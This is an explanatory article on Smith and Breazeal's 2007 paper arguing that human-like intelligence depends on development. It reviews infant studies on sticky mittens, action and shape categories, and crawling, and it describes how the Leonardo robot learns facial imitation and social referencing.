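# Linda B. Smith and Cynthia Breazeal's "The dynamic lift of developmental process" (2007)

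## What does the article claim?

*The dynamic lift of developmental process* (2007) is an eight-page theoretical article in *Developmental Science* by the developmental psychologist Linda B. Smith and the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. Smith and Breazeal ask what makes human intelligence more powerful than that of other animals and the machines of the time, and look for the answer in how it develops. They propose three principles of development, illustrate them with studies of children and with a robot from Breazeal's laboratory, and suggest that a machine with human-like intelligence may have to go through its own development.

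### Authors and setting

Smith joined Indiana University in 1977, according to the National Academy of Sciences' profile *Linda B. Smith*. Her early research was on how children sort objects into kinds. She and Esther Thelen, a colleague at Indiana, then developed a theory of infancy based on the principles of dynamic systems, the study of how things with many interacting parts change over time. The Society of Experimental Psychologists describes her work on early word learning as a further part of her career. That work is best known for the "shape bias", young children's tendency to extend a new noun to other things of the same shape.

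Breazeal, at the MIT Media Lab, built robots that interact with people face to face. The robot in the article is Leonardo. According to the lab's *Leonardo* page, the work aimed to create robots that understand "people as people", whereas most robots of the time dealt with inanimate objects. From August 2005 to May 2007, she and Smith also collaborated with the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou on a project funded by the US military. Their final report, *An Integrated Architecture for Grounded Intelligence* (2007), outlines an artificial agent whose memories and concepts reside in its systems for sight, hearing, movement and emotion.

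Smith and Breazeal wrote for what they call an "anniversary issue", the first issue of the journal's tenth volume. The Dutch national library lists an editorial and 23 articles in it, none longer than eleven pages. The short format partly explains why the argument is so compressed. The issue also includes Spelke and Kinzler's *Core knowledge* (2007), which argues the rival view that infants begin with a few innate systems for representing such things as objects, actions, number and space.

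Epigenetic robotics, the attempt to build robots that acquire abilities through a period of development, was only a few years old in 2007. Its first international workshop took place in Lund, Sweden, in September 2001, and Breazeal co-edited the *Proceedings*. In the opening paper, *Introduction: Why "Epigenetic Robotics"?* (2001), Jordan Zlatev and Christian Balkenius proposed that true intelligence requires a body, a place in a physical and social environment, and a long development in which interaction with that environment produces increasingly complex cognitive structures. They left open whether the artificial systems of the day could develop real intelligence or would remain simulations that depend on someone else's interpretation. Two years later, in *Developmental robotics* (2003), Lungarella, Metta and colleagues described the field as "still in its infancy" and listed a good set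 of design principles among its open problems. Smith and Breazeal try to provide such a set in their article.

### Lift without feathers

The title comes from an analogy with flight. Smith and Breazeal observe that a flying machine was once a fantasy, but engineers worked out the principles of flight well enough to build one. They did not have to copy the whole bird, because aerodynamic lift was essential and feathers, hollow bones, flapping wings, beaks and egg-laying were not. Builders of intelligent machines likewise need to know which parts of human childhood, such as milk teeth, long nights of sleep and parents, are essential to developing intelligence. Smith and Breazeal argue that developmental psychologists should work this out by looking for principles a machine could implement.

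The analogy with flight shows what kind of answer Smith and Breazeal want but doesn't supply it, since someone who thinks a long childhood is itself incidental, like feathers, could use the same comparison. Lift is also a quantity that an engineer can calculate for a wing no bird ever had, whereas Smith and Breazeal's principles name kinds of process without a measure of how much of each a machine would need. They admit as much when they write that "we are surely far from such an understanding".

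### The three principles

The principle of coordination is that different sensory and motor processes, such as seeing and reaching, work together in one task and affect each other. Smith and Breazeal hold that this joint activity changes the processes themselves and may let a learner find structure that no single sense could supply. Their human examples include infants wearing Velcro mittens and two-year-olds moving oddly shaped objects around.

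Smith and Breazeal take their mechanism from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. When an infant turns an object in its hands, the object's properties map onto activity in the visual system and in the systems for touch, body position and motor planning. Moving the hand moves the object, which changes the input to all of these systems. What Edelman calls re-entrant maps connect vision and the other systems in both directions. Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser had already explained why this arrangement is useful in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005). The sight and feel of an apple change at the same moments as the hand moves, so each sense can train the other without a teacher.

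Coupling to similar social partners is the next principle. A child grows up among people whose bodies and minds resemble its own, and its behavior affects their internal states as theirs affects the child's. This gives the child several correlations to learn from:

- between its own appearance and other people's
- between its own behavior and other people's
- between its own behavior and its own internal states
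- between what other people visibly do and its own internal states

Children can learn about other minds by combining the link between their own feelings and behavior with the match between their behavior and other people's. A child who smiles when pleased, and who sees a parent smile, has some evidence about how the parent feels. This evidence is only as good as the resemblance between the two, so Smith and Breazeal insist on partners who are alike both internally and externally. They illustrate this with the robot Leonardo's face-to-face play with a person.

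The remaining principle is a history of overlapping tasks. Children solve many tasks in a particular order, and the tasks share many component processes, so what a child learns in one task changes the processes it uses in another. Coordination alone would describe a way of learning one thing at a time, but with overlap and order, each piece of learning builds on earlier ones. This is what Smith and Breazeal mean when they say that development "builds on itself". Each interaction changes the components and may change the whole system, which limits and directs what can develop afterwards.

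### Self-organization, soft assembly and cascades

Self-organization is order that arises from the interaction of many parts, with no part or plan directing it. For example, people crossing a field prefer ground that is already a little trodden, and after some months there is a path that nobody laid out. Smith and Thelen's *Development as a dynamic system* (2003) uses crawling as its example. Infants crawl when they are strong enough to get onto hands and knees but not yet steady enough to walk. Smith and Thelen deny that the genes or the nervous system contain a program for crawling. In their account, an infant's body settles into crawling at that stage when the infant wants to cross a room, and walking replaces crawling once it works better.

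Soft assembly is the temporary combination of several processes to do a particular task. Someone carrying a full cup of tea upstairs uses eyes, grip, balance and legs together, each adjusting to the rest, and the combination ends when they reach the top. The abstract of the 2007 article uses the term without defining it, but Smith had explained the idea in *Cognition as a dynamic system* (2005), using the example of how cats walk. A cat keeps its alternating step on grass, hills and rubble, and even with one leg in a cast, although its muscles have to fire differently in each case. Smith argues that a fixed pattern generator in the spinal cord could not account for this, because the adapting would still have to happen somewhere else, and she calls the generator irrelevant. Writing about the cats again with Breazeal and Barsalou in 2007, she allowed that it might be one system among several.

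A developmental cascade is a chain in which one change in a child alters later experience and so changes other abilities. For example, a toddler who grows tall enough to reach the door handle can get into the kitchen, where she finds cupboards and pans and a parent tells her what they are. Smith and Gasser trace such a chain through the first year. For three or four months, an infant mostly looks and listens. Then it begins to reach, and the things it touches squeak and rattle, giving it combinations of sight, sound and touch that it could not have had before. Crawling changes its experience again. They add that the order matters, and cite experiments on kittens in which opening the eyes early disrupted the development of smell.

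Smith and Thelen use what they call nested timescales to explain how a combination that lasts a few seconds could leave something behind for a cascade to work on. Neural excitation takes milliseconds, a skill takes days or months of practice, and development takes years, but for the child it is all one stretch of time, in which each event sets the starting conditions for the next. A reach, for example, leaves a memory that feeds into the next reach. The abstract describes change that depends on "the history of soft-assemblies", meaning this kind of accumulation.

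### Where the ideas come from

Smith and Breazeal's earliest source is Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who looked for the beginnings of intelligence in infants' actions on physical things. They cite him for the principle of coordination. A companion paper, Barsalou, Breazeal and Smith's *Cognition as coordinated non-cognition* (2007), retells one of his observations. Piaget put a rattle into the hand of his four-month-old child, who could not yet reach for one. When the hand moved by chance, the rattle came into view and made a noise. This excited the baby, who moved more and made more noise. After several days of play, just seeing the rattle started the hand moving. The baby had no goal of shaking the rattle at first, but acquired one by shaking it.

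Thelen and Smith's dynamic systems theory also starts from action, but it differs from Piaget's theory over what changes as infants develop. Piaget thought infants succeed at finding hidden objects because they have learned that objects exist independently of their own actions. Smith and Thelen say that no single piece of knowledge separates infants who succeed from those who fail. Instead, many causes combine in the moment, including the delay between hiding and reaching, the layout of the table, previous reaches and even the infant's posture.

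The article's closest predecessor is Smith's 2005 paper with Gasser, subtitled "Six lessons from babies". The lessons are to use many senses at once, develop incrementally, have a body in a physical world, explore, learn among more mature partners, and learn a language. The 2007 article keeps most of them. Its principle of coordination covers the lesson about the senses, social coupling covers the one about partners, and overlapping tasks covers the one about incremental development, while the physical world and exploration feature in all the examples. But none of the three principles deals with language, even though Smith and Gasser had written that learning a shared symbolic system "changes everything" because it lets children form more abstract distinctions. That is a large omission for an account of human-like intelligence, even one of eight pages.

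In the companion paper, Barsalou and colleagues apply the same ideas to adult psychology. They propose that thinking emerges from the way perception, action, memory, reward, emotion and learning depend on one another, and argue that it is not a separate module between perception and action. They describe the same robot and conclude that its social skills came from "the soft assembly of existing processes" over repeated encounters with people.

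### How strong is the claim?

The abstract calls the principles "potentially essential to building human-like intelligence". In the last section, Smith and Breazeal go further. They write that evolution produced human intelligence through development, and so "it may only be through development" that people will understand that intelligence or hope to emulate it in machines. The word "may" makes this a conjecture, but the conjecture is that development is the only route to both goals. A person could accept the fairly modest proposal that scientists must study childhood to understand the human mind, yet reject the much bolder one that engineers must give a machine a childhood.

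The article hedges some claims more than others. It says that social coupling "may be sufficient" for a robot to develop responses that reflect beliefs about other people's inner states. This doesn't mean that social coupling is essential, since there could be other ways to produce the same ability. But the article states without qualification that many integrations across many tasks produce a flexible and inventive system.

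Barsalou and colleagues are more explicit about the alternative. They too write that overlapping training regimens "may be the only way to achieve human levels of coordination", but they also consider a hybrid machine, in which engineers start from an established theory of symbolic reasoning and connect it to modules for functions such as perception, action and emotion. They think such a machine may be feasible, at least to some extent, and accept that its success would count in favor of the modular approach. The article in *Developmental Science* contains no such concession, but the companion paper shows what Smith and Breazeal would have taken as evidence against their view.

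Smith and Breazeal present no new data and no formal model. Every experiment they describe comes from earlier publications, and they summarize the results in words, without sample sizes or effect sizes. They cite simulations and mathematical analyses by Max Lungarella, Olaf Sporns and others on how coordinated activity drives change, but derive nothing from them. In earlier work, Smith, Thelen and others had modeled an infant's choice between two hiding places as activation that builds up and decays over time, and had used the model to predict when infants would reach to the wrong place. The 2007 article has no comparable model from which a reader could work out how a robot should develop if, say, its tasks came in a different order.

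The article also does not compare a robot that developed with one that its builders engineered. Leonardo learned to match a person's facial movements to its own through an imitation game. Its makers might instead have programmed that match directly, and Smith and Breazeal do not say whether such a robot would have imitated less well or had more trouble acquiring later skills. Leonardo's learning is evidence that one developmental route works, but the "only" in their closing claim depends on other routes failing, and they did not try any others.

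## Do an infant's actions change what it can learn next?

Smith and Breazeal use Edelman's re-entrant maps, the two-way links between vision, touch and movement, to explain how acting on an object could change the systems that produce the action. For example, when an infant turns a wooden block over, it sees the outline change from a square to a narrow strip and back while feeling edges that stay the same length. The infant could not learn from either sense alone how turning the block alters its outline.

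Smith and Breazeal stress that the senses have to be both different and linked. A second copy of the same signal would add nothing, and without a link, the signal from one sense could not be used to interpret the signal from another.

In the three infant studies Smith and Breazeal rely on most, the researchers measured behavior rather than activity in such maps. If the account is right, an infant who acts should learn something that an infant who only watches does not, and the difference should show up after the action is over. Other explanations predict the same thing. A child who handles a toy may pay more attention to it, enjoy it more or get more encouragement from a parent, so how well the studies support the account depends largely on what the comparison group was doing.

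### Sticky mittens

Babies usually start reaching for things at four to six months. In 2002, the psychologist Amy Needham and her colleagues Barrett and Peterman gave younger infants soft mittens covered in Velcro and light toys with matching Velcro hooks, so that a clumsy swipe was enough to pick up a toy. Parents played with their infants this way for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Smith and Breazeal give the infants' ages as two to five months, but van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) put them at three to four months in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, their review of the 17 studies that followed.

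After the training, infants who had worn the mittens reached about seven times in four minutes, and untrained infants about five times. The trained infants also looked at the toys for longer, 68 seconds compared with 33. Smith and Breazeal conclude that practice in coordinating sight and reaching had changed visual attention. However, the trained infants had been playing with these toys for two weeks. When Needham's team put new toys in the infants' hands, the two groups looked at them for equally long. The team tested attention only after the training, so the groups may have differed from the start. The untrained infants had also gone without the daily play as well as the mittens.

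In 2010, Needham and Klaus Libertus dealt with part of this problem by adding a group of infants who mostly watched as their parents moved the toys around and touched them to the infants' hands. Time spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% in the mittens group and from 5% to 12% in the group that mostly watched. Van den Berg and Gredebäck point out that the mittens group started out reaching about twice as much. Both groups ended at roughly two and a half times their starting level, so the advantage of the mittens looks much smaller than it does from the final figures alone.

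It is also unclear whether the stickiness matters. In *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, Williams, Corbetta and Guan (2015) trained 24 infants who were not yet reaching, some with sticky mittens and some with ordinary ones, and compared them with 13 untrained infants. By day 16, only the infants with ordinary mittens touched the toy while looking at it significantly more often than the untrained group. Needham and her colleagues replied in *Sticky mittens, prickly Velcro, and infants' transition into independent reaching* (2015) that the altered mittens let bare fingers touch prickly Velcro, which may have put the infants off. In *Bare fingers, but no obvious influence of "prickly" Velcro!*, Corbetta, Williams and Haynes (2016) re-examined their data and found no sign that touching the Velcro was associated with poor reaching.

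This result is a bigger problem for the sticky mittens than for the principle of coordination. Infants in ordinary mittens were also coordinating sight and reaching, and they had to do more of the work themselves because the toys didn't stick to their palms. A theory based on the exchange between sight and touch doesn't depend on toys sticking to the mittens. But the best-known demonstration of the principle may have worked, where it worked, for a different reason than its inventors had in mind.

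Van den Berg and Gredebäck found only five studies, counting the original, that had measured reaching and grasping in separate groups of infants. Two showed an immediate gain, one showed a gain only two months later, and two showed none. The evidence on visual attention to objects was no better. Six separate samples did support an effect on how infants perceive other people's actions. In one of these studies, Jessica Sommerville and colleagues let three-month-olds use the mittens for just 200 seconds. The infants then watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. After the toys swapped places, infants who had worn the mittens looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place. They seemed to understand the reach as aimed at a particular toy. Infants who had not yet had the training did not show this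 difference in looking.

These social effects are closer to what Smith and Breazeal need, because the infants practiced one thing and got better at another. But 200 seconds is too short to teach a baby to reach, so a new motor skill can hardly be the cause. In a further study, the effect disappeared when the test used different toys from the training. Researchers also disagree about the explanation. Infants may already have abstract knowledge of efficient action, which the mittens only help them apply by letting them see what a reach is for. Or they may build this understanding from their own movements. The first proposal is close to Spelke and Kinzler's view of innate core knowledge. Van den Berg and Gredebäck think the existing data can't easily separate the two, so the most reliable result from the mittens is compatible with both sides of the larger argument.

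The review drew two replies. Libertus (2020), in *Scaffolded reaching can encourage motor development*, accepted that the results were inconsistent but argued that the overall pattern still suggests the training helps somewhat with reaching. Needham (2021), in *Learning from sticky mittens*, offered clarifications and information from a new study that might resolve the inconsistencies. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2021) answered in *Does sticky mittens training facilitate reaching and grasping development?* that they had expected clear and strong effects and were surprised not to find them.

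By then the reviewers had run their own test in Sweden, with Libertus as a co-author. In *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) registered their plan before collecting data. They randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds, 32 to a group, to use sticky mittens, watch a parent move the toys or receive no training. Over two weeks, the time infants spent reaching and grasping rose overall from 4% to almost 10% of the test. The mittens group improved no more than the others. Motion sensors on the thumb and index finger showed no difference in how smoothly the infants reached or how they opened their hands.

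This result isn't conclusive. The parents logged an average of about 90 minutes of training, rather than the scheduled 140 or so, and the infants were roughly two weeks older than in some of the earlier studies. Tape on their fingers may also have dulled their sense of touch during the tests. However, the result stayed the same when the researchers counted only infants with at least an hour of training. They suggest that two weeks of short sessions may be too little. For comparison, a toddler learning to walk takes more than 2,000 steps and falls 17 times an hour. If they are right, action still drives development, but it takes more of it than a laboratory can easily add.

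### Action and shape

Smith's own experiments with two-year-olds gave a much clearer result in much less time. In the first experiment in Smith (2005), *Action Alters Shape Categories*, a child stood at a table in front of a painted backdrop, one meter square, with grass along the bottom and a tree at one side. The experimenter showed the child a small Styrofoam object, as tall as it was wide, called it "a wug", and moved it either along the grass or up and down the tree. The child repeated the movement three times, back and forth. The experimenter then took the wug away, put out two new objects, one stretched sideways and the other upward, and asked which was the wug.

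Smith tested 120 children, averaging 30 months old. Some moved the wug themselves, some watched the experimenter make the extra movements, and some saw it standing still. Half the children chose between pairs of objects, and the rest answered yes or no to one object at a time, which left about twelve children for each combination of task and condition. Smith graphs the choice rates but does not list the exact figures. Children who had moved the wug sideways chose the wider object, and children who had moved it up and down chose the taller one. A difference of that size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Those who had only watched chose at chance level. In the yes-or-no task, moving the wug made children accept more stretched shapes as wugs, but only when the shapes were stretched in the direction they had moved it.

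The second experiment used the same design with another 120 children and a purple object that had two unequal bumps. Some children held it by the smaller bump and pushed it forward and back with one hand. Others held both bumps and rotated it with two hands. The two-handed children favored test objects more symmetrical than the original. The one-handed children did not, and in the yes-or-no task they leaned toward the less symmetrical ones. Children who only watched had a mild preference for symmetry whichever movement they saw.

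This is good evidence that a movement can change how a child groups shapes a moment later. It is less good evidence for re-entrant maps, and Smith is careful on this point. She lists four mechanisms that could produce the result:

- Children may have learned that people tend to move long things lengthwise.
- The felt path of the arm may resemble a shape.
- A moving object may look slightly stretched, and children may attend to it more closely when they move it themselves.
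- Activity in the motor system may directly alter visual processing.

The last of these is the nearest to Edelman's idea, but the experiments cannot pick it out from the rest.

The experiments also don't show how long the change lasts. A session took about half an hour, and the experimenter repeated the movement halfway through. Smith argues that children handle the same kinds of objects in the same ways every day, and that this should gradually shape how they see those objects. If people used chairs mainly to tame lions, she suggests, they would represent the shape of a chair differently. The prediction is reasonable, but a half-hour experiment can't test it. Studies of younger children give it mixed support. Van den Berg and Gredebäck cite one in which six-month-olds were better at mentally rotating an object after handling it, but not after watching, and another in which four-month-olds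 got no such benefit from training with sticky mittens.

### Crawling and the hidden toy

In the A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy several times at one place, A, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at B while the infant watches. Infants of eight to twelve months often still reach for A. Piaget attributed this error to an immature concept of objects. Smith, Thelen and their colleagues argued that, at the moment of reaching, the memory of earlier reaches to A outweighs a fading memory of the toy going to B. Their explanation fits the finding that infants make more errors when they have to wait longer before reaching.

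Ramos, Pereira and Baptista report in *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (2026) that psychologists now widely use the task as an early measure of executive function, the abilities that keep behavior flexible and directed at a goal. To succeed, an infant has to remember where the toy is now and hold back a well-practiced reach. Ramos and colleagues found 56 versions of the procedure in 53 papers. Since small changes in method affect how often infants make the error, results from different laboratories are hard to compare.

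Smith and Breazeal use the task to argue that crawling changes infants' memory for places. They cite Bertenthal, Campos and Barrett (1984), who found that infants with more experience of moving around made fewer errors. They add that putting babies in wheeled walkers led to success "months earlier". They attribute this to component processes that the task shares with moving around, such as telling places apart and carrying out different actions in order.

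The walker evidence is weaker than this suggests. Kermoian and Campos published the best-known version in 1988. According to the review *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, infants aged eight and a half months who could crawl, or who had used a walker, did better than infants of the same age who had done neither. The review's description gives no sign of random assignment. If parents decided who got a walker, the walker infants may have been stronger or more active to begin with, or have had parents who played with them more. We also can't infer from a difference at one age how many months the walker saved.

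Another study in the same review gives somewhat stronger evidence for the role of experience. Among infants aged seven and a half months, those who had been moving around for longer did better, and those with less than four weeks of practice did no better than infants who could not move around at all. If early crawlers were advanced in every way, we would expect even the new crawlers to do better than infants who could not yet move around. But infants with more practice had also started earlier, so they may have been ahead in other ways too.

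Even if walkers do help, infants without them also stop making the error at around twelve months. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, distinguish experiences that a change requires from those that only make it happen earlier. A walker could at most speed up the change. Some of what looks like the effect of coordinating the senses could also come from other people's reactions. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of early sensory and motor experience, infants who can walk are more likely than crawlers to carry things to their mothers, and caregivers behave differently toward infants as their movement improves.

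### Lasting and spreading effects

An action can immediately change what a child perceives or does, but this does not show that the change lasts or that it spreads to abilities the child was not practicing. A developmental cascade requires both persistence and spread. Practicing the piano has a lasting effect on piano playing without starting a cascade, and Smith's wug experiments show an immediate effect that may have faded within hours. The effect of the mittens training spreads to social perception, but researchers have mostly measured it straight after the training.

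Libertus and Needham do claim both, in a follow-up with Amy Joh. Libertus, Joh and Needham (2015), in *Motor training at 3 months affects object exploration 12 months later*, brought infants from the 2010 study back at 15 months and let them play with a bead maze for five minutes. Those who had worn the mittens held the toy for 56% of the time, against 32% for those who had watched and 28% for a new untrained group. According to Vanderbilt University's *‘Sticky mittens’ offer clues to infant development* (2016), 25 of the original infants took part, and the mittens group also had higher ratings for focusing attention. Libertus suggested that the children "just kept on providing themselves with new experiences" after the training ended, which is how a cascade would work, and Needham told Vanderbilt that the findings supported the idea. But the mittens group was already reaching more before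 the training, and might have stayed ahead without it.

A randomized trial with a follow-up avoids this difficulty. In *Lending a helping hand to preterm infants*, Ford, Stets and colleagues (2025) assigned 62 infants, born at 25 to 33 weeks of gestation, either to play with sticky mittens or to watch a caregiver move the toys, for up to ten minutes a day over three weeks. The mittens group made larger gains in putting toys in their mouths and in exploring them there with both hands. Over the following year, however, parents' questionnaires showed no difference in development between the groups, so the trial found no sign of a cascade. Because questionnaires are imprecise and the sample was small, the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

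The best-controlled evidence that early changes spread comes from animals. Smith and Breazeal cite experiments in which researchers reversed the natural order in which hearing and vision begin to work, and found large changes in the animals' brains and behavior. They see a parallel in deaf children, who tend to be more sensitive to movement and more easily distracted, though this comparison isn't an experiment and much else in the children's lives may differ. Both lines of evidence support the idea that the order of development matters. But the researchers changed the timing of the animals' sensory input and didn't require the animals to do anything, so these experiments can't show that an infant's own actions have the same effect.

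Smith and Breazeal leave out a more convincing human example. Anderson and colleagues describe how infants become wary of heights within two to four weeks of starting to crawl. They favor an explanation that Bertenthal and Campos proposed in 1990, in which crawling teaches infants to use the flow of scenery at the edge of their vision to sense their own movement. At a drop-off much of that flow disappears, and the infant feels unsteady. Depth perception can't be the cause of the wariness, because infants have it two or three months earlier. Falls can't explain the change either, since infants who have fallen more are hardly more cautious.

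Researchers can test the first step of this chain in a "moving room", a small enclosure whose side walls slide past a seated infant. Infants who have learned to use the flow sway along with the walls. Ichiro Uchiyama and colleagues randomly assigned some infants who could not yet crawl to practice driving a small powered vehicle, and these infants responded more strongly to the walls than those who had not driven. The paper *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* also describes infants with experience of walkers or powered vehicles as behaving like crawlers in this test. Uchiyama's team supplied the experience and then measured a change in a different ability, which the walker studies of the A-not-B error did not do. The later step, from sensing movement to fearing a drop, is a separate inference. A few infants become wary of heights before they can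 crawl, so crawling seems to be the usual route to that fear but not the only one.

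## What did the robot learn, and what was built in?

The builders of Leonardo, the robot from Breazeal's laboratory, can list what they put into it, so we can ask how much of an ability came from interacting with people and how much was there at the start. The studies of mittens and crawling are harder to interpret, partly because nobody can list everything an infant brings to its first reach for a toy. Smith and Breazeal describe three of Leonardo's abilities: copying a person's facial expressions, using the copying to estimate what the person feels, and using that estimate to decide how to treat an unfamiliar toy.

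The MIT Media Lab made Leonardo with Stan Winston Studio, a company known for its mechanical film characters. The robot looks like a small creature, is about two and a half feet tall and can't walk. The lab's project page lists 69 degrees of freedom, or separate ways of moving, 32 of them in the face. Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2004), in *Learning From and About Others*, counted 64, with 24 in the face. On either count, more than a third of the robot's degrees of freedom are in its face.

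### Copying a face

To copy a raised eyebrow, Leonardo has to translate what it sees on someone else's face into positions for its own joints. It can sense its joint angles, but it can't see its own face. Breazeal and colleagues therefore gave it an intermodal representation, a common format in which it can compare a movement it sees with its own. The format is the robot's joint angles, and the robot has to learn how to translate human facial expressions into them.

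The learning starts with the person copying the robot. When Leonardo detects a face, it begins motor babbling, which means trying out movements at random. For about five minutes, it picks one of a small set of stored facial poses, holds it for about four seconds and then picks another, while the person tries to make the same face. Each time the person seems to be imitating it, the robot stores a record of the person's face paired with a record of its own joint angles.

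The robot can't yet compare its own face with the person's, so it uses timing to judge when the person is imitating it. It counts a movement as a likely imitation if the movement begins within a couple of seconds of the robot's own and has a few seconds of stillness around it. A person who happened to yawn at the right moment would also pass this test. Breazeal and colleagues accept that such errors occur, but found that the test made the robot's learning more accurate.

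The face tracker, a commercial program, follows 22 points: two on each eyebrow, three on each eye, four on the nose and eight on the mouth. Three small neural networks, one for the mouth and one for each eye region, learn to convert the positions of these points into joint angles. Breazeal and colleagues divided the face this way because people often copied only part of the robot's expression, and a frown unrelated to the robot's brow would have spoiled the training for that region. Each network has seven hidden nodes (the units between its input and output), a number the team chose after trying several.

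Once it has stored a preset number of pairs, Leonardo stops babbling and waits for the person's face to move and then hold still. The networks convert the new expression into target joint angles. Because the tracker is noisy, these angles are sometimes impossible for the robot's face, so it doesn't move to them directly. It looks for the closest match among blends of its stored poses. For any one joint, the blended angle is

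angle = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …

where E₁, E₂ and so on are the angles of that joint in the stored poses, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. The robot begins with all the weight on the stored pose nearest the target. It then moves a small, fixed amount of weight from that pose to whichever other pose brings the blend closest to the target, and repeats this until no further shift helps. Programmers call this kind of search hill climbing.

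In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot has only two stored poses, with the brow at 0 degrees in one and 30 degrees in the other, and the target is 21 degrees. The search starts at the 30-degree pose because it is nearer. Shifting a weight of 0.1 to the other pose gives 0.9 × 30 = 27 degrees. The second shift gives 24, and the third reaches the target of 21. A fourth would give 18, which is further away, so the search stops. The real search compares many joints at once, and it finds the best blend nearby, which may not be the best one possible.

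Breazeal and colleagues tested all this on a simulated Leonardo because the physical robot didn't yet have its silicone face. They judged the matches "satisfactory" and showed pictures of several, but their results section gives no error rates. They also report that the robot could use a translation learned with one person to copy another, more reliably for the mouth than for the eyes.

The robot could also produce expressions outside its stored set, such as one cocked eyebrow. These expressions were new, but they were possible only because the builders gave each eye region its own network. A single network for the whole face, trained on poses with level eyebrows, could not have produced a cocked eyebrow. Within each region, the robot could only produce blends of the poses it was given, so practice improved its matching without widening its range.

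### Do infants learn to imitate this way?

Breazeal and colleagues based the robot on a model of infant imitation by the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore. In this model, babies begin moving their bodies at random before birth and learn which movements lead to which positions. They are born with a rough sense of which of their own body parts correspond to other people's, and they represent what they see and what they feel in a common format, which lets them compare the two. The main evidence comes from studies in which babies copied facial gestures within hours or even minutes of birth. In another study, six-week-olds reproduced a gesture they had seen the day before. If newborns can copy gestures, they can't have learned how from months of being imitated.

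Susan Jones, a psychologist at Indiana University, takes the opposite view in her 2006 paper, *Infants learn to imitate by being imitated*. Smith and Breazeal cite it for the observation that adults often copy infants' expressions. On Jones's account, a baby who smiles and sees a parent smile back gets the pairing of felt and seen movement it needs to learn to imitate.

Later evidence has cast doubt on newborn imitation, and researchers still disagree about whether it occurs. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported tests of 106 infants at four ages between one and nine weeks. The infants were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else. Meltzoff and several colleagues replied that the tests were badly designed, and that even these data showed infants copying an adult who stuck out her tongue.

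Leonardo's stored poses and rough division of the face come from Meltzoff's model, but the robot can't copy anybody until somebody has copied it, which is Jones's idea. Doubts about newborn imitation are therefore a much bigger problem for the theory that inspired the robot than for the method it uses. The robot shows that a few minutes of being imitated can be enough to learn the translation, given a good face tracker and a partner who is trying to help. Only studies of babies can settle whether they learn it this way.

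### From a copied face to a feeling

The robot's next ability depends on coupling, in which each partner's behavior affects the other's internal state. Smith and Breazeal compare this with handling an object, where sight and touch together reveal its shape. The links between two similar bodies could likewise reveal something about intentions and motives that neither partner's behavior shows alone.

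Leonardo's internal state consists mainly of two variables, valence (negative to positive) and arousal (low to high). The builders linked the robot's face to these variables, so that posing a smile sets the valence to positive. When a person smiles, the robot uses its translation to copy the smile, which makes its valence positive. A simple learning process then associates the sight of the person's smile with that state, so the robot can treat a smile as a sign of something good.

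The person's voice helps because, according to the MIT Media Lab, the robot has hardwired responses to simple features of speech such as average pitch, based on Anne Fernald's research into how adults talk to infants. If the person smiles while speaking warmly, the face and voice shift the robot's state in the same direction.

The lab calls this "a primitive form of emotional empathy". But the robot infers what the person feels from its own state, which works only if the link its builders made between facial expressions and feelings also holds for that person. For example, it would interpret a shop assistant's polite smile as pleasure.

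The builders took the link from psychology. Smith and Breazeal cite an experiment by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper (1988), in which people rated cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Some held it between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, and others between their lips, which prevents one. The teeth group rated the cartoons about 0.8 points funnier on a ten-point scale. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with nearly 1,900 people and found an average difference of only 0.03 points.

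The Many Smiles Collaboration, which included supporters and critics of the idea, then tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Its results, published in 2022, were more encouraging. People felt somewhat happier when they copied a smile from a photograph or followed instructions to form one, but the evidence for the pen method remained inconclusive. Leonardo copies smiles, so this study is more relevant to the robot than the earlier one its builders relied on.

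In people, posing an expression has only a small effect on emotion, though Breazeal and colleagues called it "sufficient" to produce the emotion. It is sufficient in the robot because they programmed the robot that way. An infant who had to learn what a smile means from such a faint signal would need many smiles, or a lot of help from other clues such as tone of voice. None of these experiments tested infants, and adults may have learned the link between face and feeling through years of experience.

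### Deciding about a new toy

Social referencing is using another person's emotional reaction to decide how to respond to something unfamiliar. Infants start doing this at around twelve months. When they see a strange toy, they look at a parent, and they are more likely to explore the toy if the parent seems pleased and to avoid it if the parent seems afraid. *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, 2005) describes how Leonardo could do something similar by combining its empathy system with a mechanism for shared attention and a memory for feelings about objects.

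The attention system gives everything the robot can perceive a score, which is a weighted sum of three kinds of information:

- the object's perceptual properties, such as its color, its movement and how near it is
- the robot's internal state, such as what it is searching for
- social signals, such as whether the person is looking at the object, pointing at it or talking about it

Leonardo looks at whatever has the highest score. A bright ball close by would normally score higher than a dull toy across the table, but the toy's score can become higher once the person turns to look at it. The robot uses the direction of people's heads to judge where they are looking.

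To see how the person feels about the toy, the robot has to look from the toy to the person's face. If it linked the person's reaction to whatever it was looking at, it would link the reaction to the face instead of the toy. The builders therefore had the robot keep track of what the interaction is about, which they call the referential focus, separately from what it is looking at now. In the 2004 design, the referential focus was the last object that the robot and the person had both looked at.

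The later version keeps a running count of votes for each object. An object gains votes when the robot or the person attends to it, and loses votes when neither does or when one of them attends to something else. The object with the most votes is the topic, so a stray glance doesn't change the topic. Breazeal (2009), in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, compares this with how children learn words. When a child playing with one object hears an adult say "It's a modi", the child checks what the adult is looking at and gives that object the name.

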